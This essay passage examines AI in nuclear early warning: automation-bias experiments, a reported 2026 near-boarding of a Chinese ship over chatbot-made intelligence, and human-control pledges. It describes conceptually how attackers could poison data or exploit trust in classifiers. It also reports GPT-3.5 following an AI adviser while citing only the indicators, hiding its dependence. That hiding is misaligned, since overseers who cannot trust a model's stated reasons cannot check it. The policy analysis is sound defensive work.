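| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice, reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI advice, clearly wrong in one of the first four | 9.1% |

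These percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, for a total of 113 participants. The groups are so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The reliable adviser raised the launch rate by 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points.

Participants knew that the AI had no information beyond the 25 indicators they could read themselves, yet some followed its false assessment against that evidence. Across all five crises, people tended to launch once their own estimate of the risk passed about 61%, only slightly below the figure in the false assessment, so the AI could prompt a launch without expressing certainty.

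"Automation bias" may be the wrong name for the experiment's result, because no group received the same assessment from a human expert. People may defer just as readily to any adviser with a good record. Most participants (68%) also reported no significant expertise. Tao expects the effect to differ in a real crisis but doesn't know in which direction. Officers might take more care when the stakes are real. They would also be under more stress, might face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and could have years of good experience with the system instead of four crises.

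Tao gave the same test to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Without AI advice, neither launched in any of its ten attempts at the fifth crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave the indicators as its reason and did not mention the adviser. An officer who read that explanation would think that two systems had independently found signs of an attack, when one had copied the other. Tao therefore recommends running such systems in parallel, without feeding one's output to another.

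### Too much trust and too little

A much larger survey experiment suggests that the distrustful players and the trusting participants could both be typical of people with different levels of experience with AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on its advice too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

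The policymakers in the exercise were unfamiliar with AI, which would put them near the averse end. Tao's participants had just watched an adviser succeed four times, perhaps enough to feel they understood it. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it. The tasks also differed. The players in the exercise discussed whether such systems deserved trust, while Tao's participants saw a specific number and had less than two minutes to act. People may express general doubts about AI and still follow it when they have to decide quickly.

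Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary adults on the grounds that relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice. The argument is weaker for a nuclear warning, which senior officers would judge. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

In 2003, US Patriot air defence missiles killed three friendly airmen in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to errors in the automated tracking and identification systems, and partly to an established practice of leaving decisions to the automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), whose case studies in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* include army and navy air defence, warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

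An attacker can use either kind of mistake. To make officers believe a false warning, the attacker needs the classifier to have a good record, and can help preserve that record by waiting until a crisis to attack. In Tao's experiment, the group that launched most often had never seen the AI fail.

Frequent attacks can lead officers to ignore a true warning. If a surveillance model reports 20 missile launchers a month and 18 are real, its analysts learn that a report is 90% likely to be true. If an enemy then causes another 60 false reports in one month, only 18 of the 80 reports are real, or about 23%, and analysts who go by the record will doubt the next real launcher. Wehsener and colleagues use the term "liar's dividend" for what an attacker gains by poisoning the data. Leaders who cannot tell which information is sound may be unable to decide, or may escalate by mistake.

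Training can reduce the bias. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that a study of West Point cadets suggested as much, although cadets' training is probably not representative of the US military. In his own article, Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI. But a reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious is like a classifier with a higher threshold, as these invented rates show:

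| Reviewer | Real warnings accepted | Fabricated warnings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the machine | 98% | 90% |
| Distrusts the machine | 40% | 10% |
| Checks a sensor that the attacker did not fool | 95% | 10% |

Training that only creates distrust moves a reviewer from the first row to the second, where 60% of real warnings are lost. To reach the third row, the reviewer also needs better evidence and time to use it. Tao found that after participants saw the AI fail once, launches returned to the level without AI. The test could not show which row those participants had reached, because it included no crisis in which the AI correctly detected a danger that they could not see in the indicators.

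### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report prepared with AI. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". The other published accounts repeat CNN's, so they don't confirm it independently.

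The incident happened in the spring, during the war between the United States and Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

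*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, describes how U.S. commanders accepted a report about a Chinese ship's cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had produced its contents and misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation before anyone acted at sea. The safeguards worked, though very late, if this closer check was a required step, but the outcome was luck if someone merely happened to have doubts.

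Distrust of machines, which players showed in the exercise, would not have helped these commanders, because the false claim reached them in the format of any other analyst's report and they had no reason to think it came from a machine. A rule that every report must state which of its conclusions came from a model would at least show a reviewer which ones to check. CNN's sources said that no single set of guidelines governs how analysts use or check these tools. The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that some officials felt the new tools pressured analysts to work faster.

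This was a false positive, but nothing in these accounts suggests an attack. The system was a chatbot answering a question, rather than a classifier labelling a sensor reading. The case shows that a machine's false report can get past several people and cause military forces to move, as an attacker would need it to. It doesn't indicate how hard it would be to cause such a report deliberately.

One possible method is to plant false information where a model will find it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that militaries increasingly mix secret intelligence with commercial and public data because their AI systems work better with more data, and that this gives an enemy more to corrupt. A forged cargo document on a public website, for example, would be deception or poisoning rather than an evasion attack, because the model might read the forgery correctly. The article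 also states that the supposed nuclear parts were bound for Iran, but according to The Straits Times, CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

The officials who stopped the boarding had more time than a missile warning would allow. A cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, and its crew can do little to change what it carries. An ICBM may arrive in half an hour, which may leave time to call another command post but not to trace the sources of a report.

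### Malfunction or attack?

Once people know that a warning was false, they still have to find out whether someone caused it. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which the think tank RAND Europe published on 29 September 2026 for the British Foreign Office, considers how attacks on military AI could affect relations between rival states. It analyses five scenarios involving AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure. It concludes that it is hard to tell a deliberate attack from the ordinary failure of a fragile model or to establish who was responsible, and that both problems create opportunities for miscalculation.

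An invented example shows why this is worse in a crisis. Suppose that 95 of every 100 sudden failures in a surveillance model are ordinary faults and 5 are attacks. Then tension rises, and leaders assume that attacks have become ten times as frequent. They expect 50 attacks for every 95 faults, so they put the chance that the next failure is an attack at about 34%, up from 5%, even though that failure may look exactly like one that nobody worried about a month earlier.

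Leaders who mistake a fault for an attack may retaliate against a state that did nothing, but if they dismiss a real attack as a fault, the attacker can use the same method again. RAND Europe adds that tools for attacking AI are becoming available to non-state groups, which increases the number of possible suspects. It also warns that an attack meant only for conventional forces could accidentally hit nuclear forces, because the two share communications.

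The best evidence of an evasion attack is probably the input the classifier received. If engineers still have it, they can compare it with readings from other sensors, run it through other models, and look for changes that no natural scene would produce. This analysis takes much longer than a missile's flight, and it is impossible if the system passed on only its conclusion and deleted the image, as Danks feared some surveillance systems would.

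RAND Europe recommends that governments review serious incidents and share what they learn with allies. However, its findings suggest that governments may hesitate to admit that a classifier was fooled, because even the belief that a country's AI is vulnerable can make its defences less credible to enemies and allies.

The study also recommends recovery plans and fallback options for military AI and NC3. A warning system could fall back on older rule-based software that runs alongside the classifier on the same sensor data, though a good decoy could still fool both. Someone also has to decide when to switch. If a few odd alarms are enough to make operators abandon the classifier, an attacker can force them back to a less capable system at any time.

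A fallback also needs people who can work without the machine. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a related study of conventional command systems, concludes that personnel must keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to operate when systems degrade. Officers who only confirm a classifier's alarms may gradually lose the ability to read the underlying sensor data, which their predecessors used to show that the 1979 attack warning was false.

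### What the promises of human control cover

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The first promise appeared in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, quotes the review's commitment to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year.

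In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former official who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement, but he counted it as a success that both governments published the same sentence about the meeting.

The American commitment includes actions that inform the president's decision, which could be read to include judging a missile warning, while the statement with China covers only the decision itself. Chris McGuire, the other former official, thinks the limit should apply only to the decision. He calls it "profoundly wrong" to summarise the policy as "no AI in NC3", and expects AI to bring great benefits to early warning.

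The policy statement in the US defence authorisation act for 2025 is narrow in another way, because its three safeguards cover only the weapons, the orders and the people who carry out the orders.

| Commitment | What it requires | Does it protect against a fabricated warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | A human in the loop for critical actions that inform or carry out the president's decision | Perhaps: a person would handle the warning, but might believe it |
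| US-China statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise three safeguards on weapons and orders | No |

Suppose a classifier labels a harmless heat source a missile launch. An officer reviews and confirms the alert, advisers brief the president, the president orders retaliation, and crews carry it out. This sequence would satisfy all three commitments, even though it began with a false report, because people acted at every later stage. The commitments are still useful because they rule out a machine that launches by itself, but the people in control can only be as well informed as the evidence allows.

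Governments have also left the scope of human control vague. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), finds broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions this covers. In China, the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers mainly to software and applications for command systems, whereas the US definition includes situational awareness, which early warning supports. Two governments could therefore sign the same statement about AI in NC3 and disagree on whether it applied to a classifier that detects missile launches.

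Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising, and back general principles with safety standards and reliability tests. A rule aimed at false warnings could forbid treating two alarms as independent if both came from trained models reading the same sensor. Such a rule would be hard to verify because, as Vaddi points out, states keep the role of AI in their armed forces secret. Horowitz still expects states that doubt their forces could survive a first strike to take more risks with AI, so the states that most need the rule may also be the least willing to accept it.

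### Asking the other side

Wehsener and colleagues recommend hotlines and other crisis links, and RAND Europe wants states to set up communication channels with their adversaries to prevent miscalculation. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could give leaders information that their own sensors lack, although it cannot make a warning more accurate.

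During an alarm, the obvious use of a call to the other side is to ask whether it has launched anything. A denial would prove little, because a state that had launched would probably deny it too. The call could be more useful if it produced evidence that could be checked. In the cargo ship case, an offer to let inspectors open the containers would have been much stronger evidence than a statement that they held ordinary goods. It is harder to think of similar evidence for a missile that may land in ten minutes.

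A channel can do more before and after an alarm. States already reduce confusion by announcing missile tests in advance. They could also announce exercises with many decoys, which a classifier might otherwise mistake for launchers leaving their bases. After a false warning, a government whose bombers had started their engines could explain the reason before the other government drew its own conclusions.

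The channel would also help if a third party had fabricated the threat, because both governments would have a reason to compare what their sensors had recorded. But the attacker might also try to jam the channel or send false messages over it. Both sides would need to agree before a crisis on how to confirm who was speaking.
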